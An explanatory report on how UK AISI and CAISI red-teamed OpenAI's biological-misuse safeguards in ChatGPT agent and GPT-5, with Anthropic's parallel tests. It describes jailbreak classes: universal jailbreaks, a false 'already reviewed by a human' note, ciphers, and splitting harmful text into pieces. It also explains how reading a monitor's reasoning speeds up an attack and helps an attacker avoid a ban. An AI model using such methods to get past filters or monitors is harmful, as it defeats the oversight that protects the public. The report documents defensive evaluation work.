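# How the US and UK governments tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

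## The institutes, the models and the safeguards that were tested

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards that OpenAI had built to keep its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Both government teams examine advanced AI models before and after release. The tests covered ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025, and GPT-5, which followed on 7 August.

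Most of the public record of these tests comes from OpenAI itself, mainly from the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and a later blog post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A system card is the safety document that OpenAI publishes with a model.

### The two institutes

The British government launched its institute on 2 November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the launch made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* gives an earlier name for the taskforce, the Foundation Model Taskforce.

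The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper to Parliament, explained why ministers wanted such a body. Few private organizations were testing the most advanced systems, the companies that built these systems did most of the testing, and outsiders could not verify the results. The government also argued that only states could test whether a model threatens national security, because those tests require sensitive knowledge about weapons. It wrote that the institute "is not a regulator" and would neither declare any system safe nor be responsible for release decisions.

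On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. This seems right for biology, since the 2023 paper had already put biological and chemical science among the first things to evaluate.

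The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at about the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described its job as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and advising on how to reduce them. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", a much more combative tone than Kyle's. Biological testing remained part of the institute's work. Lutnick's department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", including biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons.

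The department also listed what CAISI may do: write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified evaluations, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and coordinate with other agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments. Nothing on the list lets CAISI require a test, inspect a model without the company's consent, or delay a launch.

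The institutes took part under voluntary agreements, and neither could have blocked ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. That decision lay with OpenAI. OpenAI's post *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) describes who takes part in it. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the remaining risk and the strength of the safeguards and advises the company's leadership, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. The institutes' influence depended on OpenAI's willingness to act on what they found.

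The American office has changed further since then. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had advanced a bill to write the office into law, which would make it harder to change by announcement. In September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". By November the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported a recent request that its officials answer informally to a White House office. The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the office has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. During the 2025 tests it was still CAISI, housed in NIST.

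### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT agent carries out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. It belongs to the same family as o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem in a long chain of thought before they reply. The agent combines two older products: deep research, which compiles reports from many sources, and Operator, which navigates websites by clicking and typing in a remote browser. OpenAI added a terminal for running code, with limited network access, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. The research ability matters most for biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested the agent for OpenAI, found it better than o3 at tasks that depend on gathering and comparing sources, and roughly level with o3 on other tasks.

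GPT-5 is a set of models with a router that chooses which one answers. The fast model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, answers harder ones. The router chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit cues such as a request to think hard. The biological safeguards apply to gpt-5-thinking, which succeeded o3, and to a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini.

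OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, and three weeks later gpt-5-thinking, as High capability in biology. In its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model needs special safeguards, this level is for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI applied it as a precaution, and stated in both system cards that it had no definitive evidence that the model could provide such help.

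OpenAI's policy is not to release a model labelled High-capability until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risks, so the safeguards had to be good enough before either launch.

### Whom the safeguards are meant to stop

A threat model sets out who might cause harm, by what route, and where along the route the technology would help. OpenAI developed its threat model with outside specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology. In the main pathway, a novice uses a model to acquire or make a known biological agent and then deploy it. OpenAI's June post described such novices as people with basic relevant training. The specialists also warned that a model might directly help experts to create, modify and deploy known agents, and OpenAI took measures against this too.

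To find where a model would make a difference, the company and its advisers worked through how various attackers might obtain or alter a known respiratory virus, and broke the process into phases with dozens of techniques. They marked a step as critical when an attacker could not do without it, it came up across different types of attacker, and AI would give central help with it. They also estimated that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months.

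Much of the safeguard design is based on that estimate, as is the attention that OpenAI and the institutes gave to universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its makers trained it to withhold. If a model were trained never to help anyone bake bread, a user might find a phrasing that gets it to reveal the oven temperature, but he would need other jailbreaks for the flour, the yeast and what to do when the dough fails to rise. A universal jailbreak is one reusable way of prompting that gets forbidden answers across many questions, so he could use it for all of these. OpenAI's bug bounty, a program in which selected outsiders look for flaws, tests for universal jailbreaks by requiring participants to climb a "ladder" of several steps with a single jailbreak strategy.

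A universal jailbreak can greatly improve an attacker's chance of avoiding a ban. In a hypothetical project, he needs 30 forbidden answers, and each attempt carries a 2% chance of being flagged and banned. With a universal jailbreak that works every time, he makes 30 attempts and has a 0.98^30, or about 55%, chance of going unnoticed. If he needs ten attempts for each answer, he makes 300, and the chance drops to 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. This calculation excludes the attempts needed to find the universal jailbreak, which may be very numerous. But a skilled person could find it once and share it with people who lack that skill. OpenAI therefore called preventing universal jailbreaks the core focus of its work, and the UK AISI team set out to find them.

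The argument looks weaker for experts, who may need only one or two missing answers that an ordinary jailbreak could supply. A patient user might also collect harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions and put them together himself. OpenAI listed this among the remaining risks and judged it low. The company also acknowledged in June that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how people would make a biological weapon.

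### What the rules forbid

Defining what the safeguards should block is difficult in biology because much of the knowledge is dual-use. The same laboratory skill can help make a vaccine or a weapon. OpenAI sorted the content into classes and decided how to handle each one. It was also building a program to give vetted institutions more access than the public has.

| Class | What falls in it | Ordinary user | Vetted researcher (planned) |
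|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help tied to real weapons work, unlikely to have any legitimate use | Refusal | Refusal |
| High-risk dual use | Help of real practical value in making, changing, growing or using self-replicating biological agents | A general answer at most, without usable detail | A detailed answer |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations and overviews that would not equip anyone for laboratory work | An answer | An answer |

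The middle row is the difficult one. It includes work on vaccines and medicines, so a strict rule hinders scientists, while a loose one helps people who want to cause harm. Experts also do not fully agree on where the boundary is. OpenAI acknowledged this and wrote that its policy leaned toward blocking too much.

### The protections, in order

Bread is a useful example again, this time under the real rules, which allow it. A user asks why her sourdough starter, a live culture of yeast and bacteria, has stopped bubbling and how to revive it.

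The first safeguard applied to her question is the model's own training. OpenAI trained both models to refuse every request for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable assistance on dual-use topics. Neither rule applies to a question about sourdough, so the model drafts a reply. OpenAI had changed the training method for GPT-5. Older models learned either to help or to refuse outright, depending on whether the request was allowed. That approach is brittle when a user disguises his purpose, and it suits biology badly, because a question may deserve a general explanation but not a set of instructions. The newer method, called safe-completions, focuses more on whether the output is safe than on what the user intends. The model can then partially answer a risky question that an older model would have refused.

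OpenAI placed two automated filters around the model. The first, the topical classifier, is a fast model that checks whether content is about biology. If it is, the content goes to the second filter, a reasoning model that inspects it more closely. A question about train times would stop at the first filter, but the sourdough conversation probably goes on to the second, because yeast is biology. OpenAI does not explain why it uses two filters, but the likely reasons are speed and cost, since a reasoning model takes time to run and most conversations are not about biology. An attacker who disguised biology so well that the classifier failed to recognize it would never face the stronger second filter. OpenAI therefore set the classifier to catch nearly all biological content, even though this causes many false alarms.

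That stronger filter is the reasoning monitor, which OpenAI also calls the generation monitor. It is a reasoning model that determines which of the content classes, if any, a response belongs to, and therefore whether the user may see it. For example, advice on feeding a sourdough starter is low-risk at most, so the user may see it, even though the words "propagation" and "self-replicating biological agent" in OpenAI's high-risk class could literally apply to a starter. A list of banned keywords would handle such cases badly, which may be why OpenAI gave the task to a model that can reason about context.

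Both filters run on all traffic to ChatGPT agent, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. They scan the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools, and the final output at several points in each conversation turn. GPT-5 launched with the same filter models as ChatGPT agent, so a weakness UK AISI found in one product's filters could also matter for the other.

Account enforcement acts against users rather than individual answers, and it works more slowly than the filters. Automated systems scan conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat, human experts review suspicious cases, and OpenAI bans the users involved. It also tries to catch banned users who return under other accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. Enforcement is the fallback when a determined attacker gets answers past the filters. OpenAI claimed that it would detect such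 misuse and respond before severe harm followed. That claim depends on the threat model's assumption that an attacker would need weeks or months, because a ban is too late once he has everything he needs.

OpenAI also offered GPT-5 through its API, the interface other companies use to build a model into their own products. It was the first model released there that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology. People using those products reach the model through a developer, and OpenAI may not be able to tell whether the developer or the end user is seeking something dangerous. OpenAI therefore introduced a field called safety_identifier that lets a developer tell its end users apart. OpenAI may then withhold output from a flagged user until the monitoring system has cleared it, or block only that user. When OpenAI sees repeated harmful requests, it recommends that the developer use the field,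 and it may revoke access if the developer declines.

The last protection, rapid repair after launch, is based on the assumption that some attack will get through. A team at OpenAI gathers reports of jailbreaks from social media, the bug bounty and the product's own traffic. It checks that it can reproduce an attack and that the systems missed it, then patches the filters, updates the policy and the tests, and identifies any need to retrain the model.

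### Testing the protections and testing the model

Safeguard red-teaming, the main subject of the work with UK AISI, means attacking a system's protections to find where they fail. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do without those protections.

OpenAI's capability evaluations included tests of a helpful-only model, a version with its refusal training removed or reduced. Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought that graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience would gain the most. Inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgment, and some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach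 to evaluations* describes a related aim of estimating a model's "counterfactual impact", meaning how much more a bad actor could do with the model than without it. OpenAI based the High designation on evidence of this kind, counting together a series of gains over earlier models that were each minor alone.

Red-teamers assume the model has the capability and test whether anyone can reach it. In one campaign before the launch of ChatGPT agent, 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to extract dangerous material through the product's web interface, with the model's training and early versions of the filters in place. OpenAI noted that most expert attackers cannot judge how harmful a biological answer is and most biologists have no experience in breaking models, so it paired them for the most sophisticated tests.

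Both kinds of test can make a system look safer than it is. A model may score badly in a capability evaluation because the testers failed to draw out its full ability, which is why OpenAI describes its own scores as a lower bound. A red team may find no weaknesses because the protections are strong, or because the attackers ran out of time or ideas.

In practice, capability testing and safeguard testing overlap. UK AISI also received helpful-only models for its red-teaming, presumably because testing the filters requires a model that will produce content for them to catch. The founding paper of 2023 had listed abilities useful to malicious actors separately from attacks on safeguards, which ranged from whole systems to single components. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported that CAISI and UK AISI each evaluated the model's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities as well as its safeguards.

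### Timeline, May to September 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | UK AISI begins red-teaming OpenAI's biological safeguards |
| 3 June | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| 18 June | OpenAI announces that it expects upcoming models to reach High capability in biology |
| July | CAISI and OpenAI work on finding security flaws in AI agents, ChatGPT agent among them |
| 17 July | OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent |
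| 7 August | OpenAI launches GPT-5 |
| 12 September | OpenAI publishes its account of the work with CAISI and UK AISI |
| 25 September | NIST publishes a notice, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) |

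## Agreeing the terms and giving the testers access

### The agreements

OpenAI's arrangement with the American institute dates from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI's predecessor. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*, an announcement of 29 August, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly study how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could probably have stopped sharing its models without breaking the law.

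In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it had given CAISI early access to gpt-5-thinking under a "newly signed, updated agreement" for scientific collaboration and for evaluations before and after deployment. It did not say when it had signed the agreement or what had changed. Testing before and after release was not new, because the 2024 memorandum already provided for it. The ChatGPT agent system card, published three weeks earlier, did not mention the agreement, so CAISI may have examined that product under the old terms.

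CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Like the earlier agreements, these cover evaluation before release and assessment afterwards. They allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. NIST added that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

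The same announcement says CAISI had renegotiated its older partnerships to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". It is unclear whether OpenAI's updated memorandum is the one it signed before GPT-5 or a later one.

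Less is known about the British terms. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) refers to voluntary agreements with both institutes, but neither OpenAI nor UK AISI seems to have published theirs. The British text available in full is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is UK AISI's parent department and published the memorandum on 21 July, more than two months after the red-teaming began and four days after ChatGPT agent's launch. Most of it is about economic growth, infrastructure and AI in public services. A short final section provides that OpenAI and the government "may" expand the existing partnership with UK AISI, for instance through a new program for sharing technical information, but it sets no rules for testing.

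The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, but it is "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which leaves room for a separate contract. OpenAI probably asked for at least a confidentiality agreement when it handed over models without their guardrails.

| Agreement | Date | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the US AI Safety Institute | August 2024 | An announcement |
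| OpenAI and UK AISI, on testing | Not public | General descriptions from both sides |
| OpenAI and the British government, on AI opportunities | July 2025 | The full text |
| OpenAI and CAISI, updated | By August 2025 | One sentence in the GPT-5 system card |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | An announcement |

The US government has not become more open about such terms since. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed its page about the new agreements by 11 May, though NIST's site has a version. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, and according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, it did not release the text.

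Without the texts, outsiders cannot tell how much notice OpenAI must give before a launch, what an institute may publish about its findings, or what protects an institute's access if politics intervenes. Politics did intervene in September 2026, when the White House wanted American officials to review new models before the British tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

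### Who decided what counted as misuse

OpenAI's September post says UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies". The ChatGPT agent system card says both institutes attacked OpenAI's models and monitors with "specific queries provided by OpenAI". The company therefore wrote the rules and, for at least part of the testing, chose the forbidden questions. It did not mention supplying queries for GPT-5, so the testers may have had more freedom when testing that model.

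Testers have good reasons to accept the developer's definition. They cannot tell whether a filter has failed unless they know what its designers want it to block. With a fixed set of questions, they can repeat an attack after each repair to see whether the result changes, and try a jailbreak on the whole set to check whether it is universal. And when a model breaks OpenAI's own rules, OpenAI can hardly dispute that something went wrong.

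But a tester who accepts the definition of a jailbreak gives up the chance to show that it is wrong. Suppose OpenAI's policy forbade bread recipes but allowed general explanations of fermentation. If a tester got the model to explain fermentation so well that anyone could bake bread from the explanation, the finding would be important but would not count as a jailbreak.

Something similar may have happened in OpenAI's own red-teaming of ChatGPT agent. The 16 people with biosafety-relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, and 16 of these submissions exceeded the company's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI either patched the system or decided after manual review that its policy allowed the content. It did not publish how many submissions it resolved each way. In the manual reviews, OpenAI was interpreting its own policy, though it may have been right every time.

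A developer can also overlook a danger altogether. OpenAI itself listed "incomplete policy coverage" among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit. Testers who use only OpenAI's questions are unlikely to discover a route to a weapon that OpenAI never thought of, yet a government's sensitive knowledge about weapons would be most useful for spotting a missing category. UK AISI had the internal policy guidance, so it could have raised such gaps with OpenAI, but the public record does not show that it did. The repairs OpenAI described in September concerned engineering, enforcement and classifier training, and OpenAI did not mention changing what the policy forbids.

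### The five kinds of access

OpenAI did custom work to give UK AISI more than an ordinary account. The September post lists five kinds of access. UK AISI confirmed the general picture in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short post published alongside the companies' own. It wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both provided "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

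**Safeguard prototypes.** Testers can use a prototype to find out whether the next version of a filter will fail, while there is still time to change it and a failure endangers nobody. They can also attack successive versions to see whether a repair has worked. UK AISI's early rounds used the older o3 model with an earlier set of protections, and the universal attacks found in those rounds later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent too. Outsiders get only the released product, so they cannot practice before launch. A developer may change a prototype after the test, so someone has to check the result again on the version that users receive.

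**Helpful-only models** let testers challenge the filters without jailbreaking the model first, and so find out what would happen if its training to refuse failed completely. They also let testers measure how much a jailbreak worsens the model's answers, by comparing a jailbroken answer with the helpful-only model's. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, found a possible way past the monitoring system, but it made the output much worse. An ordinary attacker has no helpful-only answer for comparison, and may not know enough biology to notice that the answer he gets is poor. Sharing these models is risky because a thief would have no refusals to overcome. OpenAI lists protection against the theft of a helpful-only model among its main safety claims.

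**Internal policy guidance.** The system cards summarise what OpenAI forbids, but UK AISI could read the internal guidance, so it could target the boundary between permitted and forbidden answers, where a filter is most likely to make mistakes. It could also tell whether a worrying answer got through because the monitor missed it or because the policy allowed it, which are problems that need different fixes. An outsider has to guess the boundary from many refusals, and each attempt may get their account flagged for enforcement.

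Testers who can read the reasoning monitor's chain of thought learn why an attack failed and can adjust the next one, while an outsider learns at most that the answer did not appear.

Seeing the monitor's reasoning can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose an attack has ten features, each with two possible settings, and only one of the 1,024 combinations gets past the monitor. An attacker who sees only whether each attempt succeeded will need about 512 attempts on average. If the monitor's reasoning reveals one wrong feature after every failure, they will need at most 11. If each attempt carries a 2% chance of a ban, as in the earlier example, the attacker has a 0.98^11, or about 80%, chance of keeping their account through 11 attempts, but only about a 0.003% chance through 512. Real attacks are more complicated, and a model's written reasoning may not fully explain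 its decision. But the example shows why seeing the reasoning speeds up testing so much, and why an attack that UK AISI found quickly could be very hard for an outsider to find.

OpenAI turned off selected protections so that UK AISI could examine parts of the system separately. Measuring each layer alone helps testers work out whether the layers back each other up. Suppose the model's refusals and the reasoning monitor each miss one dangerous request in ten. Both would miss the same request one time in a hundred if their failures were unrelated, but as often as one time in ten if the same disguise fooled them both. Testers can compare the combined result with these two extremes.

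OpenAI also disabled the system that bans accounts, since UK AISI would otherwise have kept losing access during its work. Ordinary attackers would still be subject to bans. During the red-teaming of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran two days of testers' traffic through its enforcement process. The process sent every active red-teamer to the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts.

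### What CAISI received

OpenAI's descriptions of CAISI's access are shorter. For ChatGPT agent, both institutes received early access to prototypes and the queries that OpenAI had chosen. For GPT-5, both received early access to gpt-5-thinking. In both system cards, however, OpenAI mentioned access to the policy text and the monitors' chains of thought only for UK AISI, and attributed that access to a "longer-term collaboration". In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI also included the design of the monitoring system in the information it gave UK AISI.

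| Access that OpenAI reported in 2025 | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking | Yes | Yes |
| Prototype safeguards | Yes | Yes, for ChatGPT agent |
| Helpful-only models | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Internal biological policy | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Reasoning monitor's chain of thought | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Protections and bans switched off | Yes | Not mentioned |

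CAISI may well have had a model with reduced or removed safeguards for its capability tests, even though none is mentioned. NIST wrote in 2026 that developers frequently supply CAISI with such models. NIST's notice of September 2025 gives no details of access and refers readers to the companies' posts.

If CAISI's access really was narrower, timing may be one reason. UK AISI had been attacking the biological safeguards since May, while CAISI was renamed in June and got an updated agreement sometime before August. The institutes may also have divided the work. OpenAI's September post covers biological safeguards under UK AISI and describes a different project with CAISI, a security test of ChatGPT agent for which early access helped the team understand how the system was built. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the two institutes' work on the biological safeguards as equally deep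 tests that reached the same result.

### Anthropic's parallel collaboration

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day as OpenAI's account, describes tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and stop jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic reported giving both institutes the same resources, which suggests that nothing about CAISI itself ruled out deep access.

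Anthropic's main lesson was that government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses when they can see more of the system. Like OpenAI, Anthropic provided prototypes, helpful-only models and detailed policy information, including specific prohibited requests, but it described the range of configurations more fully than OpenAI did. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defenses. This breaks a hard problem into smaller ones, whereas an outsider has to beat all the defenses at once.

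Anthropic also shared the architecture of its safeguards, its safeguards reports and a record of known vulnerabilities. It wrote that these documents let the testers concentrate on valuable areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". A list of known vulnerabilities saves time, but it may also draw testers toward the kinds of failure the company already understands.

Anthropic gave testers live access to the classifiers' scores instead of a monitor's written reasoning. A score is less informative than an explanation, but a computer can easily use it to compare how close two attacks came to succeeding. This probably suited the institutes' automated methods. Anthropic reported that the institutes had built a system that gradually improves attacks, and that it had recently turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic did not say in the post whether the system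 used the scores.

The testers also found simpler problems. A false note saying that a human had already reviewed the content could get it past an early classifier. Other attacks hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching that one attack. The company also credited the institutes with questioning the evidence behind its threat models.

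Anthropic also wrote that single evaluations are useful, but that testers who stay with a system for longer come to understand it and find more complex flaws. It communicated with the institutes daily during critical phases, while OpenAI and UK AISI met roughly once a week. Neither company compared its approach with a shorter or shallower test, and both had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success. Their agreement is still some evidence for the approach, because giving this much access takes staff time and exposes a company's secrets.

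### Deep access and realistic access

Testers with deep access look for flaws using information an attacker would not have, while those with realistic access work under the conditions an attacker would face. OpenAI commissioned several tests closer to realistic access, and their results give some idea of the difference.

For GPT-5, 19 people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours over ten days looking for jailbreaks through the API, and reported 46. Only three contained specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons development, and it judged that the reasoning monitor would have blocked all three. FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the API and did not find a jailbreak that got past every layer and still produced good answers. On a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that organizes red-teaming contests, participants made 28,367 attempts, of which 277, just under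 1%, led to high-quality jailbreak reports. The system blocked participants every four messages on average. UK AISI found a jailbreak that evaded all the layers.

Deep access plausibly helps testers find more vulnerabilities per hour, and OpenAI made a similar point when it wrote that the access made red-teaming more efficient. But UK AISI also worked with OpenAI for months, while FAR.AI tested GPT-5 for a week, and UK AISI's team may have been more skilled at this task. OpenAI has not published how many hours UK AISI spent, so outsiders cannot calculate its rate.

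Deep access also makes sense because attackers may not stay ignorant of how the safeguards work. Cryptographers usually assume that an enemy knows everything about a system except the secret key. A chatbot filter has no such key, and its protection depends partly on attackers not knowing how it works. They could find out from a leak or long experimentation. Potential attackers also far outnumber government testers and can keep trying for as long as the product is available. Giving a small team better information partly makes up for this.

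Testing with deep access cannot directly show how hard an attack would be for an outsider. OpenAI argued that a real attacker would have set off many flags while developing UK AISI's jailbreak and would eventually have been banned. That seems likely, but it is an estimate, because UK AISI worked with bans switched off. The two-day enforcement trial provides some support for it, although OpenAI does not report that those red-teamers were trying to avoid detection. A determined attacker might use several accounts, or develop most of the attack on another company's model and try it on ChatGPT only at the end.

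A better test would combine the two approaches. Testers with deep access would first find the weaknesses. A separate team with ordinary accounts and no inside information would then look for the same kind of attack while enforcement was running, and count the accounts it lost. OpenAI does not report that anyone did this for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.

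## Finding and fixing universal jailbreaks, round by round

With this access, UK AISI and OpenAI tested and strengthened the safeguards in rounds from May to August 2025. In each round, UK AISI attacked a prototype of the safeguards and reported what got through, and OpenAI then strengthened them. The teams met about once a week without a fixed schedule, and OpenAI wrote in its September post that technical staff joined in to work on particular problems. OpenAI also built special test configurations in response to UK AISI's results.

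UK AISI's team included specialists in breaking models and specialists in biosecurity. They looked for universal jailbreaks by hand and with automated techniques, and used what they knew about the system's design to create attacks.

Repeated rounds of testing can find flaws that one long test might miss. Testers who can exploit a large vulnerability have little reason to look for smaller ones until it is fixed. Later rounds also let testers attack the fixes, which may have flaws of their own.

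OpenAI described the work as continuous and not tied to any one launch. But it published each system card on launch day, so each card covers only the testing and fixes done by then.

### ChatGPT agent: four rounds and seven attacks

UK AISI first tested o3, which had an earlier set of safeguards, probably because ChatGPT agent was not yet ready for testing. OpenAI reported in the agent's system card that four rounds of testing and patching turned up seven universal attacks. It wrote that "they" found the attacks in a passage about both institutes, but then praised only UK AISI's investigations, so UK AISI most likely found all seven. The work began at most eleven weeks before the agent's launch on 17 July, so each round, including repairs, took less than three weeks on average.

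All seven attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. This may point to a problem, because if OpenAI had already repaired the o3 setup by then, the repairs did not carry over to the new product. Nothing went wrong if OpenAI made the repairs after trying the attacks on the agent, but it did not say which came first.

By launch, OpenAI had patched all seven attacks, and it wrote that it would share the updated system for further testing. UK AISI had presumably tested some of the earlier patches by continuing to attack the system. The patches from the last round had not been retested when OpenAI published the system card.

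The total of seven universal jailbreaks is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish how many forbidden questions an attack had to work on to count as universal, or how many such attacks UK AISI found in each of the four rounds. If the count fell from round to round, the testers may have been running out of ideas that worked, but if it rose, they were probably improving faster than the safeguards.

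The total also doesn't show how many attacks nobody found. A method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake could help here. Suppose a second team had searched the same system independently and found six universal attacks, including three of UK AISI's seven. That would suggest the second team finds about three-sevenths of all the attacks, so its six would imply a total of about 14. The two teams would have found ten different attacks between them, leaving about four. This method assumes that every attack is equally easy to find, which is surely false for jailbreaks, so the true number would probably be higher. OpenAI did not report such a comparison.

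### GPT-5: one way past every layer

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reported that UK AISI had found "multiple" jailbreaks that overcame gpt-5-thinking's trained refusals without making the model less capable. The reasoning monitor then flagged the model's output.

By OpenAI's own measure, the model's training had improved. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with biosafety-relevant doctorates, gpt-5-thinking gave a safe response 92.1% of the time without help from the filters, compared with 82.9% for o3. But those prompts were a fixed set from an earlier campaign, whereas UK AISI could adjust its attacks until one worked, so a high score did not mean the model would resist an attacker who adapts.

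Only the filters can block jailbreaks like these. FAR.AI had raised a similar concern after spending 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which could be used to bypass some layers of safeguards but not all, and warned that relying heavily on monitoring created a potential single point of failure. According to OpenAI, FAR.AI still thought the agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

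One of UK AISI's jailbreaks got past every layer of GPT-5's biological safeguards, including the monitor. OpenAI's wording suggests that it left the model's abilities intact, so the answers were probably as good as the model could give. On 7 August, the day GPT-5 launched, OpenAI wrote that this jailbreak "is being patched", so the public could use the model before the fix was finished. OpenAI argued that a real attacker would have been banned first. OpenAI also had not resolved some of FAR.AI's findings on GPT-5 by launch, and it planned to strengthen the system after deployment.

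ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 shared their filters, so OpenAI did not test the filters again for GPT-5, and the GPT-5 card repeats the scores published in July. The shared filters also meant that one patch could protect both products. But this jailbreak might also have worked on ChatGPT agent, which was already open to the public, if it could overcome that model's refusals. OpenAI did not report whether anyone tried it on ChatGPT agent.

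Five weeks later, OpenAI reported in its September post that it had improved its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks from UK AISI. The set may well have included this jailbreak, though OpenAI did not discuss it separately.

### Why the counts do not add up to a total

In its September post, OpenAI wrote that it had triaged "more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports" from UK AISI. That figure covers the work on both products since May, so it probably includes the seven attacks on ChatGPT agent and the jailbreaks of GPT-5. Adding them all together would almost certainly count some flaws twice.

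The counts also use different units. One report may describe several related jailbreaks or a product fault that is not a jailbreak, and two reports may describe the same attack on two products. OpenAI said the 277 reports from Gray Swan's contest yielded six distinct groups of jailbreaks. It could honestly have given either number as the result.

| System tested | What UK AISI found | State of the repair at publication | Retest published? |
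|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with earlier safeguards, then early versions of ChatGPT agent | Seven universal attacks over four rounds | All patched (17 July) | No, but OpenAI planned further testing |
| gpt-5-thinking | Multiple jailbreaks that beat the refusals but not the reasoning monitor | Not stated (7 August) | No |
| gpt-5-thinking with all its safeguards | One jailbreak that evaded every layer | "Being patched" (7 August) | No |
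| Safeguards for both products, May to August | More than a dozen vulnerability reports, probably including the findings above | Repairs described by type, without a list (12 September) | No results for individual repairs |

### Three kinds of repair

OpenAI grouped its fixes into engineering changes to the product, changes to how it enforced its policy, and further classifier training. It did not publish how many reports led to each type.

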